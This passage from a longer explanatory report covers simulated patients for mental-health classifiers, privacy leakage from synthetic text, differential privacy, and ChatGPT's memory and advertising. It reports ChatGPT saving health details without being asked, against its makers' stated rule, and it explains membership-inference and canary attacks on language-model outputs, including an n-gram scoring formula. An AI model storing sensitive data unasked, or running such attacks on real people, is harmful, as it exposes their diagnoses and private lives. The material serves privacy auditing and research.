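The simulation got differences between groups wrong in both directions. The gap in average depression scores between people with low and high incomes was 4.8 points in the simulation and 2.0 in reality. In reality, Black Americans score 0.33 points higher than White Americans on average, but this gap disappeared in the simulation. A model may therefore caricature one difference and erase another, and a developer who has no real data can't tell which has happened.

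Developers would not discover any of this by reading a sample of simulated interviews. They need to compare the whole set with real people, for example by checking how often each symptom occurs and how much people with the same score or attachment style differ.

### From invented patients to real ones

Simulated data can be unrealistic and still useful for training. *The Average Patient* describes a simple model, trained on simulated answers, that predicts from the first eight PHQ-9 questions whether a person would report thoughts of death or self-harm, the subject of the ninth. In a test on 5,747 real people, it distinguished those who reported such thoughts from those who didn't about as well (AUC 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the simulator) as models trained on the same number of randomly chosen real people (0.76 to 0.78).

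But the predicted risks were far too extreme. For people with high scores on the first eight questions, the model predicted a risk of 73% to 99%, but only 38.5% to 57.5% reported such thoughts. Adjusting the predictions with data from 1,000 real people largely fixed this. The AUC did not reveal the problem because it measures only how well a model ranks people, so Soares and colleagues' classifiers could be just as overconfident.

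De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, also tested models on real people after training them only on invented ones. The language model Mistral Small played 2,500 people with different backgrounds, filled in the PHQ-9 and explained each answer. The researchers then trained a model to estimate the score from the emotions in the explanations, the links between their concepts, and details of the invented person.

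The trained model ranked the pairs correctly about 95% of the time on diaries that Mistral Small had written as people with very low or very high scores. This fell to 69.5% on transcripts of real speech from 63 people with diagnosed depression and 52 without. With 115 people, the estimate is much less uncertain than with nine. The interval runs from about 60% to 79%, so the model did better than guessing but far worse than on invented people. Part of the drop may be because the researchers lacked most of the personal details for the real speakers.

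The estimated scores were also much too low. The median was 6.4 for the depressed patients and 5.1 for the others, and the usual threshold for depression is 10. When the researchers set a new threshold using the real diagnoses, 62% of the classifications were correct, compared with 55% if the model had called everyone depressed.

De Duro and colleagues had first tried the diary test with a different language model, Qwen. Its invented patients had also given very good results within the simulation, but with most prompts the trained model could not reliably tell low-scoring diaries from high-scoring ones. Good results on simulated data therefore don't show which simulator to trust.

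### What a reliable classifier would offer therapists

Attachment classifiers could be useful in therapy. Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana (2025), in *The Language of Attachment*, explain that therapists can adapt to a patient's attachment style, which helps the two work together and prevents breakdowns in their relationship. An early estimate would also give therapists, who mostly work alone, a way to check their own impression. Experts can already identify attachment style from the transcript of an ordinary therapy session, but this takes about 90 minutes for a one-hour session, and few therapists have the time.

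Bredgaard and colleagues trained their models on 78 real therapy sessions, each with a different patient. Their best system correctly classified 67% of passages from the 12 sessions reserved for testing, compared with 62% for always answering "preoccupied". It recognized only 14% of the passages from avoidant patients and classed most of the rest as preoccupied.

Confusing avoidant and preoccupied patients is the worst possible mistake, according to Bredgaard and colleagues, because therapists should treat them in almost opposite ways. Mistaking a secure patient for an insecure one does less harm, since secure patients tend to benefit from therapy either way. Soares and colleagues' AUC figures don't show how often their classifiers confuse the two insecure styles.

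Real data was scarce here too, as the collection had only 20 avoidant patients. Simulated interviews could help fill such gaps if combined with real ones. In the experiment on thoughts of death and self-harm, adding simulated patients to a small set of real ones raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.05. But when the set had 100 or more real people, adding simulated patients also made the predicted risks less accurate. A few dozen more real interviews with avoidant patients would probably help more than thousands of simulated ones, but they would cost far more.

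### Whose privacy the method protects

Soares and colleagues list patient confidentiality among the benefits of their approach. No patient's words were used to train the classifiers in the synthetic rows of the table, so those classifiers can't reproduce anyone's childhood story. This is a real gain for people who might otherwise have had to hand over their interviews.

The best results still required interviews with real patients, 17 for the shift and nine more for the test. Without the shift, the AUC was only 0.62 to 0.69. The system used a single average of the 17 interviews, which reveals little about any one person, but the company still had to obtain and process all of them.

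The researchers also embedded the real answers with a commercial OpenAI model that is offered as an online service, so the patients' answers probably left the researchers' own computers. Bredgaard and colleagues kept their therapy transcripts on their department's system for privacy reasons, even though this limited the models they could use. A developer who wants the privacy benefits of synthetic data could run an open embedding model locally, and Soares and colleagues already used one for the simulated memories.

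The London interviews came from a psychotherapy study described in a 2005 doctoral thesis. The participants could not have foreseen that their answers would help test software that guesses attachment styles. Even without diagnostic labels, the interviews are sensitive because the participants talked about their parents, losses and traumas.

Synthetic training data also does not protect the people whom the finished classifier profiles. If a company uses the classifier to find out which users fear abandonment, those users lose the same privacy whether it was trained on interviews with patients or with invented people like Leonard Fitzgerald. Training on invented people can even make a system look more ethical than it is, because the company can truthfully say that it used no patient data. Soares and colleagues mention possible misuse for unintended purposes, which synthetic data does not prevent.

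### A lower barrier to building a profiler

The need for clinical data used to hinder misuse as well as research. To build an attachment classifier, a company needed patients who would agree to an interview, trained coders and usually the approval of an ethics board, which could ask what the classifier was for. Soares and colleagues instead needed access to two language models, which generated about half a million words. Someone with no access to patients could copy this part of the project in an afternoon, since the prompts are public.

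The shift is hardly an obstacle either, because it works with unlabelled text, and a chatbot company has plenty of that from its own users. Nobody has shown that the method works on ordinary chats, which are very different from interviews about childhood. But a companion chatbot could easily ask about a user's parents, and Peters and colleagues found that a chatbot that asks the right questions can assess people without seeming any less natural.

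Testing is harder, because it requires people whose attachment style is known. A responsible clinic must still test its classifier, so synthetic data saves it only some of the work. A company that wants to exploit anxious users could skip this and simply measure whether the users it flags spend more money. Synthetic data may therefore make misuse easier without helping as much with building good clinical tools.

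Zero-shot prompting worked poorly when Bredgaard and colleagues tried it. Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, identified the attachment style correctly only 29% of the time, worse than guessing among three styles. Newer models may well do better. If so, a company won't need synthetic data to start profiling, but a small classifier trained on such data would still be much cheaper to run on millions of users.

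AI companies could refuse to generate simulated patients, but this would also block good uses such as counselor training. *The Average Patient* cites a randomized study in which practice with simulated clients changed the measured skills of more than 90 novice counselors. A request for an interview with an avoidant man who had a strict father looks the same whether the transcript will be used to train a counselor or a profiling classifier.

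## Whether synthetic conversations reveal the people behind them

The simulated interviews of Soares and colleagues contained no patient's words. Many developers instead generate synthetic conversations from real ones to keep what makes the originals useful, such as how people with a particular problem describe it. A hospital could then give outside researchers a synthetic version of its records and keep the real ones to itself. But Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phantoms and Disclosures* that the patterns that make private data worth imitating often also make it sensitive.

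A developer can create synthetic conversations by fine-tuning a language model on real ones and having it write more, or by giving a model one real conversation at a time to rewrite. Either way, a reader of the synthetic text may learn something about the real people.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has someone's record, or a good guess at its content, and tries to find out whether the developer used it. If all the records come from patients with depression, confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Researchers also use the attack as a general privacy test. According to *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025), a system that resists it also resists worse attacks, such as reconstructing a record.

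Researchers usually report the AUC, along with how many members the attacker finds while mistaking only a few non-members for members. The second measure matters because a blackmailer, for example, would rather be sure about ten people than do slightly better than chance on everyone.

### Tracing planted records

Researchers measure leakage by adding artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and checking whether an attack can detect them. Meeus and colleagues created 1,000 canaries and added a random half of them, 12 times each, to about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, on this data and had it write the same number of new excerpts. The attacker sees only the new text and has to work out which canaries the model trained on. The researchers repeated the experiment with 120,000 news articles.

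The best attack counts pairs of neighboring words. Suppose a canary contains "soggy finale". From the synthetic text, the attacker estimates how likely "finale" is to follow "soggy":

P(finale | soggy) = (count of "soggy finale" + 1) / (count of "soggy" + V)

V is the number of words in the vocabulary, and adding 1 keeps pairs that never occur from having a probability of zero. If V is 10,000 and "soggy" occurs 40 times, three occurrences of "soggy finale" give 4/10,040, while none gives 1/10,040. The attacker multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs in the canary. Common phrases can raise this product even if the canary wasn't in the training data, so the attacker divides it by its average for four reference models, two trained with the canary and two without. A high ratio suggests that the canary was in the training data.

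The table compares this attack with one that can query the fine-tuned model directly.

| Training data | Planted records | AUC from synthetic text alone | AUC with access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary reviews | 0.741 | 0.911 |
| Film reviews | Unusual machine-written text | 0.620 | 0.999 |
| News | Ordinary articles | 0.676 | 0.993 |
| News | Unusual machine-written text | 0.654 | 0.996 |

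Releasing only the synthetic text is clearly safer than releasing the model, but the text still leaks information about the training data. The model memorized unusual canaries best, yet they were harder to detect from the synthetic text than ordinary ones, because a model that has to write film reviews rarely reproduces strange text. With canaries made of nearly random words, the attack on the synthetic text was no better than guessing. An auditor who plants only random strings could therefore wrongly conclude that the data is safe.

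For film reviews, the easiest canaries to trace began with 30 ordinary words and continued with odd ones (AUC 0.76). Even with these canaries, an attacker who wrongly flagged 1% of non-members as members identified only 7% of the actual members.

Nobody would notice these traces by reading the text. About 30 of a canary's 49 word pairs appeared in the synthetic text when the model had trained on that canary, compared with 28 when it had not. Eight-word sequences almost never reappeared, so a search for copied passages would have found little or nothing.

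The experiment favored the attacker, who knew the rest of the training data and could train reference models on it. Repeating each canary 12 or 16 times also made it much easier to trace. Chatbot users do return to the same worries, but rarely in identical words.

### Real disclosures and coincidences

A synthetic email may contain a phone number that belongs to a real customer. The model may have memorized the number, or it may have made up a plausible one that happens to be someone's. To distinguish the two, Amin and colleagues, who mostly work at Google, randomly split the real data and generate synthetic text from only one half. They then look in that text for details that occur in just one person's record. A match with the unused half can't come from the developer's use of that record, so they call it a phantom disclosure.

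A model fine-tuned on half of a dataset of invented financial documents produced 763 matches with personal details in the dataset. Of these, 492 matched details in the half used for fine-tuning and 271 matched details in the unused half. Presumably about 271 of the matches with the used half were also coincidences, which leaves roughly 220 real disclosures. Coincidences are common because a model can generate realistic phone numbers and names and can learn which area codes are typical. If the data was public, the model may also have been trained on it before fine-tuning.

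Asking a model to rewrite the records did not reliably protect them either. Amin and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash not to copy sentences and to leave out personal information, but in one collection of postings, 116 of the 121 matching details still came from the half used for rewriting.

A text's content can also reveal that it was in the original data, even when none of its phrases survive. One comment on the *New York Times* website asked whether FIFA would void the titles of three Colombian football clubs backed by drug money. The rewritten version made the same point in other words and named the same clubs. Amin and colleagues compared embeddings and reached an AUC of 0.93 for such comments and 0.86 for tweets. The canary method of Meeus and colleagues, which tests planted records instead of real ones, reached only 0.51 for both collections.

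Counting matches can also be misleading. The rewritten comments shared 1,358 sequences of 11 to 20 words with the used half and only 10 with the unused half, but this was not proof of a leak under the researchers' test. A single copied passage of 30 words contains 155 such sequences, so a few comments could account for nearly all the matches.

The method takes little compute because it needs no additional models, but the data owner must set aside some records before generating anything. It finds only the kinds of details the auditor looks for.

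### Differential privacy and the meaning of epsilon

Instead of testing for leaks afterwards, a developer can limit them in advance. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has one additional record, and let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into synthetic text. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

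P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the limit. At ε = 0, the two probabilities are equal and the synthetic text reveals nothing about the record, but it can't reflect any of the other records either. At ε = 1, adding or removing the record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Most practical systems also allow a tiny probability, called delta, that the limit fails.

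Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a clinic's dataset includes a session with a patient named Anna, and initially gives this a probability of p. After seeing the synthetic text, the attacker's confidence can be at most:

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^−ε)

The table shows this ceiling for an attacker who starts from even odds and for one who starts from 1%.

| Epsilon | Highest confidence from even odds | Highest confidence from 1% |
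|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At epsilon 8, the guarantee would still allow an attacker to be almost certain, so calling a dataset "differentially private" means little without the epsilon value. But these limits are for a perfect attacker, and real attacks do much worse. When Amin and colleagues generated text from the financial documents with an epsilon of 10, they found 26 matching personal details. Of these, 15 came from the half of the documents they had used and 11 from the half they had not, a difference that chance easily explains. At such a high epsilon, however, confidence has to come mostly from tests like this one, and a better attack could still find something.

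It also matters whether the limit applies to each record or to each person. If Anna had 20 sessions and each counts as a separate record, the limit for all of them together is an epsilon 20 times the stated value. At a stated epsilon of 1, the formal guarantee would do almost nothing to hide her presence in the data.

### What the noise costs, and who pays

Developers usually make fine-tuning differentially private by limiting how much each training example can change the model and adding random noise to every update. This can ruin the text the model generates. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) used this method to fine-tune GPT-2 and its smaller version DistilGPT2, both from 2019, on Reddit posts about poverty. To measure the quality of the generated text, they trained another small model on it and tested how often that model predicted the next word correctly. Without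 noise, the accuracy was 24% for GPT-2's text and 18% for DistilGPT2's, but it fell to about 5% at epsilons from 1 to 4. The researchers describe much of the text generated with noise as "word salad".

Another method, Aug-PE, avoids noisy training. A general model writes candidate texts, and the private data influences only which of them are kept, through noisy statistics. With GPT-4o mini, the accuracy was still 32% at epsilon 1. But one example, generated without noise, was a generic story of homelessness that lacked details such as family structure. Researchers studying how poor families cope would learn little from either kind of text.

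Adding noise to protect privacy damages small datasets more than large ones. The noise needed to hide one person is about the same in both, but a small dataset has fewer other people to make the common patterns stand out. A clinic with a few dozen recorded sessions therefore loses more useful information than a chatbot company with millions of conversations. Small mental health datasets also need more protection, because they contain a higher share of rare cases, which models are more likely to leak (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025, *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models*).

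Adding noise to protect privacy probably obscures small groups in a dataset the most. In a collection like that of Bredgaard and colleagues, enough noise to hide any one of the few avoidant patients could easily also hide what they have in common, while the patterns of the larger preoccupied group might survive. A therapist's tool trained on the resulting data would then work poorly for the patients it already recognized worst.

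### Whether unusual records stay more exposed

Average leakage can be low even when a few people are badly exposed, just as average accuracy hid how badly Zaman and Garimella's model did on women. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) looked for badly exposed records among hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU laws. They compared randomly chosen records with outliers, whose content is unlike the rest, and with records that have rare combinations of labels, such as those of patients with at least eight additional illnesses.

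Each real record appeared in the data only once, unlike the canaries of Meeus and colleagues. Still, when a model fine-tuned without differential privacy generated the synthetic text, attackers found 34% to 61% of the outliers in three of the four collections while wrongly identifying at most 5% of non-members as members. They did worse on outliers among the discharge summaries, but found 28% of the patients with many illnesses.

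Differential privacy helped a lot, cutting the average AUC for outliers from 0.80 to 0.59 in the three collections that leaked the most. But at epsilon 4, outliers were easier to detect than random records in every comparison for the fine-tuned model, by 0.02 to 0.06 in AUC. When Sun and colleagues attacked both kinds of record under identical conditions in the posts about side effects, the gap was 0.13, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which limits the worst case for everyone but allows some people to be closer to the limit than others.

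Some of the remaining leakage may be an artifact of how it was measured. The researchers tried 32 ways of scoring the records and reported whichever worked best, in tests with only about 50 members each. In one case, at epsilon 0.5, they report finding 16% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. Differential privacy at that setting allows at most 8%, or 14% if replacing one record with another counts as two changes, so luck probably explains part of the 16%.

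Sun and colleagues also report that the top tenth of records accounts for about 40% of the leakage that remains under differential privacy, compared with 10% if leakage were spread evenly. But their measure adds up only the positive scores, and if the scores were pure noise following a bell curve, the top tenth would account for about 44%. The records at the top also changed from one release to the next, and neither length nor unusual content reliably predicted which ones they would be. Noise would produce this pattern, although it could also mean that each generator exposes different people. Either way, a clinic can't just remove a few risky records beforehand and has to test each release.

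The audit did not compare demographic groups, so it can't show whether women or ethnic minorities are more exposed. People from a small minority could be outliers in a clinic's data if their lives or ways of speaking differ from those of most patients, but researchers would need to test this.

### A counselling corpus made from public posts

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe MindChat, a Chinese chatbot for mental health support, and MindCorpus, the set of about 5,700 synthetic counselling sessions they created to train it. They began with about 11,000 descriptions of people's problems from two public counselling platforms. A language model cleaned up each description, filled in missing context and arranged it into a character, a plight and a demand. Other models then played the client and the counsellor,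 while a third evaluated each of the counsellor's replies and a fourth rewrote the poor ones.

Four postgraduates with expertise in psychology rated MindChat third among nine models, behind the much larger DeepSeek and Gemini and well ahead of the model it was built from. A chatbot trained this way could help many people who can't get a therapist.

The developers also used federated learning, in which each institution trains the model on its own computers and sends a central server only the changes to the model. In the experiment, the ten themes of the corpus stood in for ten institutions. Each added noise to its changes before sending them, which the developers describe as differential privacy with an epsilon of 1.

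The measured benefit of the noise was small. An attack that checks how predictable a session is to the model reached an AUC of 0.7245 with noise at epsilon 1 and 0.7374 without noise. Another of the three attacks did slightly better against the model with noise (0.6945) than against the one without it (0.6920). Xue and colleagues conclude that the noise makes the model more resistant to attack, but with only 200 members and 200 non-members, differences this small could be chance. The stated epsilon is also doubtful. The developers calculated the noise for one update, but their standard setup has 100 rounds of updates, and the privacy loss adds up.

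The attacks also used synthetic sessions as the "members", so the results show how well an attacker can tell whether MindChat trained on a particular invented conversation. They don't show whether someone could read that conversation and recognize the person whose post inspired it. Amin and colleagues' method could test this if some of the 11,000 posts were never used. Without such a test, nobody knows how much MindCorpus reveals about the original posters.

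### Private seeds and public models

Ma and Rajtmajer's own method starts from a private post and hides it step by step. Software first masks structured details such as phone numbers. A summarizing model then writes several shorter versions and keeps the five that best preserve the meaning and mood. The system picks one using noisy scores, and a general language model expands it into a new post and then rephrases it. Finally, the system discards the posts most similar to the originals and those a small model predicts too easily, then masks personal details again.

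This produced much better text than noisy training did, with a next-word accuracy of about 35% for GPT-2 at epsilon 1. The method also resisted three membership attacks without noise when Microsoft's open model Phi-4 wrote the text, with AUCs of 0.54, 0.51 and 0.50. But with noise, the AUCs for the four models tested ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. An AUC of 0.37 is no safer than 0.63, since the attacker can reverse the ranking.

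The noise can't help much because the formal guarantee covers only the choice among the five summaries. All five describe the same private post, so the person's story goes into the next step whichever one the system picks. In one example, the writer had become homeless with a twin sister and the sister's autistic daughter. The synthetic version kept the twins, the autism, the homelessness and being a month behind on payments, so a relative would probably recognize the family. This example came from a run without noise, but adding noise to the choice of summary would not have removed these details.

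Ma and Rajtmajer consider this kind of detail a strength because it makes the data useful for studying hardship. They also warn that an attacker could combine many synthetic posts to rebuild profiles of individuals, especially where rare combinations of details recur. They tested posts one at a time, which would not detect such an attack.

### The people outside the dataset

Synthetic data partly protects the patients whose conversations it draws on. It can leave out their names and wording, and with carefully added noise it can leak so little that audits struggle to detect anything. But a rewritten life story may still be recognizable.

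As with the invented interviews, this does not protect the people whom a finished system profiles. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) used synthetic conversations to measure how much a single chat reveals about the user. Claude played 240 people based on an American health survey and talked to a chatbot about feeling low, with instructions to treat personal information as private. Another model then tried to infer 21 attributes, including age, occupation, severity of depression and use of medication. It recovered 33% to 41% of each profile, and 239 of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Real users might be easier or harder to profile than a model playing them.

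Differential privacy doesn't protect groups from what the data shows about them either. It is meant to hide Anna's presence in the data while preserving patterns that many patients share, since the data would be useless without them. If the sessions show that anxiously attached people write more about themselves, a classifier can learn this from the synthetic version and apply it to people who never visited the clinic. Even if Anna refused to take part, under a strong privacy guarantee the classifier would be almost the same, and it could still profile her the next time she wrote to a chatbot.

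## What ChatGPT's memory stores about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature keeps details from one conversation and uses them in later ones. If Anna once wrote that she missed her ex and couldn't sleep, ChatGPT might still have a note about a breakup and insomnia a year later. Such notes would make her easier to profile because they condense her earlier chats.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories, according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something, such as a trip to Singapore in July, but ChatGPT could also add entries on its own. To save an entry, it called a tool named "bio" during a conversation. The tool stored a short sentence about the user, which ChatGPT could use in later chats.

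### What 2,050 saved memories contained

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied data that 80 ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, had requested from OpenAI and donated. The data contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. The researchers traced each memory back to the message that triggered it.

Only 84 of these messages (4%) contained a request such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96% of the entries without a detectable request, and 40 of the 65 users had apparently never asked it to remember anything. This didn't break OpenAI's rules, which allowed ChatGPT to save details that might be useful later. But people who have never asked ChatGPT to remember anything have little reason to check what it has saved about them.

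The researchers then had GPT-4o label the entries. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data, as European privacy law defines it, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion. Of the users, 54% had at least one entry with specially protected data, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless users asked. But 7% of the 2,050 entries is about 144, so even if all 84 requests had concerned protected data, about 60 of these entries would have been saved without a request.

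GPT-4o's labels are only roughly accurate. In a sample of 100 English entries, two of the researchers agreed with each other about personal data 88% of the time, but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time. If GPT-4o's count is correct, a program that never flagged personal data would label about 72% of the entries correctly. The figures for users are even less reliable, because users with memories had about 32 entries on average, and a single wrong label was enough to put someone in the group with protected data.

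GPT-4o also found mental states in 52% of the entries. One was about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, and another was about a user who sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. But 73% of these entries concerned desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% concerned emotions, or about 150 of all 2,050 entries. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on 93% of these judgements, but a program that always answered "no" would reach about 90%, because most of the seven types of mental state are rare.

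So personality scores did not make up half of ChatGPT's memory. Dash and colleagues are concerned instead because goals and intentions last longer than moods and show what a person is trying to achieve. Someone selling career coaching would probably find the entry about fear of failure more useful than a high neuroticism score, because the entry also shows what the person fears.

### Whether the entries were true

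Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appear somewhere in the user's history, which includes earlier memories. Only 47% appear in the message that triggered the entry. The paper reports the 84% as the share of memories "directly grounded" in what users said, but it is an average share of words and shows little about whether an entry is true. A word like "wants" will turn up in almost any long history, and an earlier mistake in memory counts as support for a later one.

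In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history and judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased something the user had said. Another 14% followed logically from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. The researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with almost 94% of them. Some entries probably seemed unsupported only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o hadn't seen.

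Some memories went beyond what the user had said. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is reasonable and harmless, but the same kind of guess could lead ChatGPT to save that a user has panic attacks when the user was asking on behalf of a friend.

### Passing symptoms in a lasting record

A second audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), used the donated histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that Zaman and Garimella had searched for demographic clues. It covered 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users and 7,051 memory records from the 766 of them who had any. Zaman and Hoque looked for English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu requests to remember something, allowing for misspellings. Only 4.6% of the records followed such a request, so the finding of Dash and colleagues also holds for a much larger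 group of users in very different countries.

Llama 3.3 labelled 21% of the conversations as containing personal health information. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers instructed the model to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, and students and worried relatives often don't mention that they aren't asking about themselves.

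The model also found health information in 41% of the memory records, yet it gave 82% of all the records a score that means "no personal health data". These figures can't both be right. In most of the 41%, what the model found was a person's age, gender or occupation, which the researchers count as health information when it gives context to a medical question. A safer estimate is 18%, the share of records that did not get the "no personal health data" score.

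Zaman and Hoque's main conclusion is that ChatGPT's memory turns temporary symptoms into permanent diagnoses. In one example, ChatGPT recorded in the present tense that a user had a persistent dry cough and a low fever in the evenings. Another record included a farmer's age and attendance at a local rehabilitation program for severe depression. The researchers replaced identifying details before publication, but the original record might well have been enough to identify the farmer in a small town.

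They did not count how often this happens, and some of their figures suggest that memory filters out many complaints. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, while the share of high-risk records was about 3.6% in both. The saved entry also still describes the cough as a symptom, so "diagnosis" is too strong a word for the entry.

But the entry doesn't say when the cough began or whether it ended. Missing dates matter even more for psychological profiling, which looks for lasting traits. Someone who reads "User feels lonely" can't tell whether the user had a bad weekend or has been lonely for ten years. In the Kent State interviews, a model mistook one busy week for a sociable personality even though it had the whole conversation. A profiler who has only the memory entry is even less likely to notice that the feeling was temporary.

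### From a list to a summary

OpenAI has since replaced the system that both audits examined. In April 2025, it added a background process called dreaming, which collects information from past chats without being asked. In January 2026, it improved ChatGPT's search of old conversations for Plus and Pro subscribers, so that ChatGPT could find and link to a chat from a year earlier, as Business Today's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT with smarter history search and memory* (2026) reports.

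The larger change came in June 2026, when a new version of dreaming began combining many conversations into one continually updated memory. Users now see a summary of it instead of a list of entries. The system can also update memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. This could prevent some of the problems that Zaman and Hoque describe, but coughs and loneliness have no set end date as a trip does, and people rarely tell a chatbot when these have passed.

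The new memory is harder to inspect. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, and the list of sources below an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Zaman and Hoque write that, as far as they know, the data users can export no longer contains the memory entries. If so, researchers can't repeat either audit on the new system with donated exports.

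Users can still switch back to the old list where OpenAI offers the option, and some preferred it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user said the list had been a way to configure ChatGPT and called its replacement "really disruptive".

Users have several other controls, but most of them leave some data stored. The locked chats in the table, a feature from October 2026, hide a conversation behind a PIN. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, points out that OpenAI still stores these chats and uses them for training.

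| What the user does | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT brings the subject up less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using the entry | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The conversation disappears | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalize answers | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
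| Starts a temporary chat | ChatGPT saves no memories from it | Existing memories, which it may use unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" at the start |
| Locks a chat | New messages don't affect other chats | Whatever ChatGPT remembered before |

To remove one fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up and every other source that contains it, including files and connected apps such as Gmail. Someone who mentioned their depression a year ago and now regrets it will probably have to search for these sources.

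OpenAI's statements about whether ChatGPT remembers sensitive information don't quite match. On a help page about its yearly review feature, OpenAI writes that it trains ChatGPT not to remember things like health details unless users explicitly ask. On the memory page, it warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". The audits suggest the second statement is closer to what happens.

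### What memory is good for

Memory saves people from explaining themselves again in every chat. In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks which flash equipment to buy. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it takes into account the user's camera, housing and two flash units, and warns that probably no single trigger will fully work with both flash units. A vegetarian likewise has to mention their diet only once to get suitable recipes.

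ChatGPT's memory scored higher on OpenAI's own tests in 2026 than in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. ChatGPT recalled facts about users correctly in 82.8% of cases, up from 67.9%, and followed their preferences in 71.3%, up from 55.3%. Its score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

Sensitive information can be the most useful kind to remember. A recovering alcoholic may be glad if ChatGPT plans a holiday without wine tastings, and someone with a chronic illness may be tired of describing it. A ban on storing health information would make ChatGPT worse for these users, who would have to keep disclosing the same facts.

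### Advertising based on chats

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By August, it had expanded them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below answers for adults on the Free and Go plans, and OpenAI says they don't influence the answers.

ChatGPT chooses ads based on the current conversation. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, it can also use past chats and memory if the user has personalized ads turned on. Users can turn this off, delete their ad data, or avoid ads by paying or accepting lower usage limits. OpenAI does not offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland for now. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see chats or memories.

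Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use conversations with its AI features to choose ads and other content on its platforms, such as posts and short videos. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might then see hiking groups or ads for boots. Users can adjust what they see but cannot opt out, so MacRumors (2025) concludes that the only way to keep conversations out of the system is not to use Meta AI.

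Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. This promise applies only to ads. OpenAI doesn't allow ads near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. This rule covers only where ads appear, so it is unclear whether a memory from a conversation about anxiety could affect the choice of an ad in a later chat about recipes.

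Neither company names personality, loneliness or relationship problems among the excluded topics, although OpenAI presents its list as examples. A breakup may not count as a health topic, since it is not an illness. Advertisers on ChatGPT can provide "context hints", OpenAI's term for descriptions of the kinds of conversations in which their product would be relevant. A dating service could presumably describe conversations about being single again.

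Neither company says that it estimates personality traits to sell ads, and an ad system may not need to. If anxious people click more often on a certain kind of ad, a system that learns from clicks will show it to people who write like them, without labelling anyone as anxious. A rule against psychological profiles might not cover this, and the advertiser would not know it was happening, since it receives only totals.

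### The setting where people share information

Many people would object to such an ad even though they typed the information themselves. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. It holds that people share information under the rules of a particular setting, and that passing it on in a way that breaks those rules violates their privacy. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on what the information is about, who receives it and on what terms. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to inform a specialist but not the patient's employer, even though the information is the same in both cases and was never completely secret.

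The theory, applied to chatbots, distinguishes several uses of data that the phrase "sharing data with OpenAI" lumps together. A user who mentions insomnia wants ChatGPT to use the remark to answer the next question, but may welcome or be disturbed by its use a year later in a conversation about holiday plans. Passing the remark to an advertising system changes its purpose, even if it never leaves the company. Zaman and Hoque argue that saving a symptom to memory already breaks the rules, because users expect a health question to stay within one chat.

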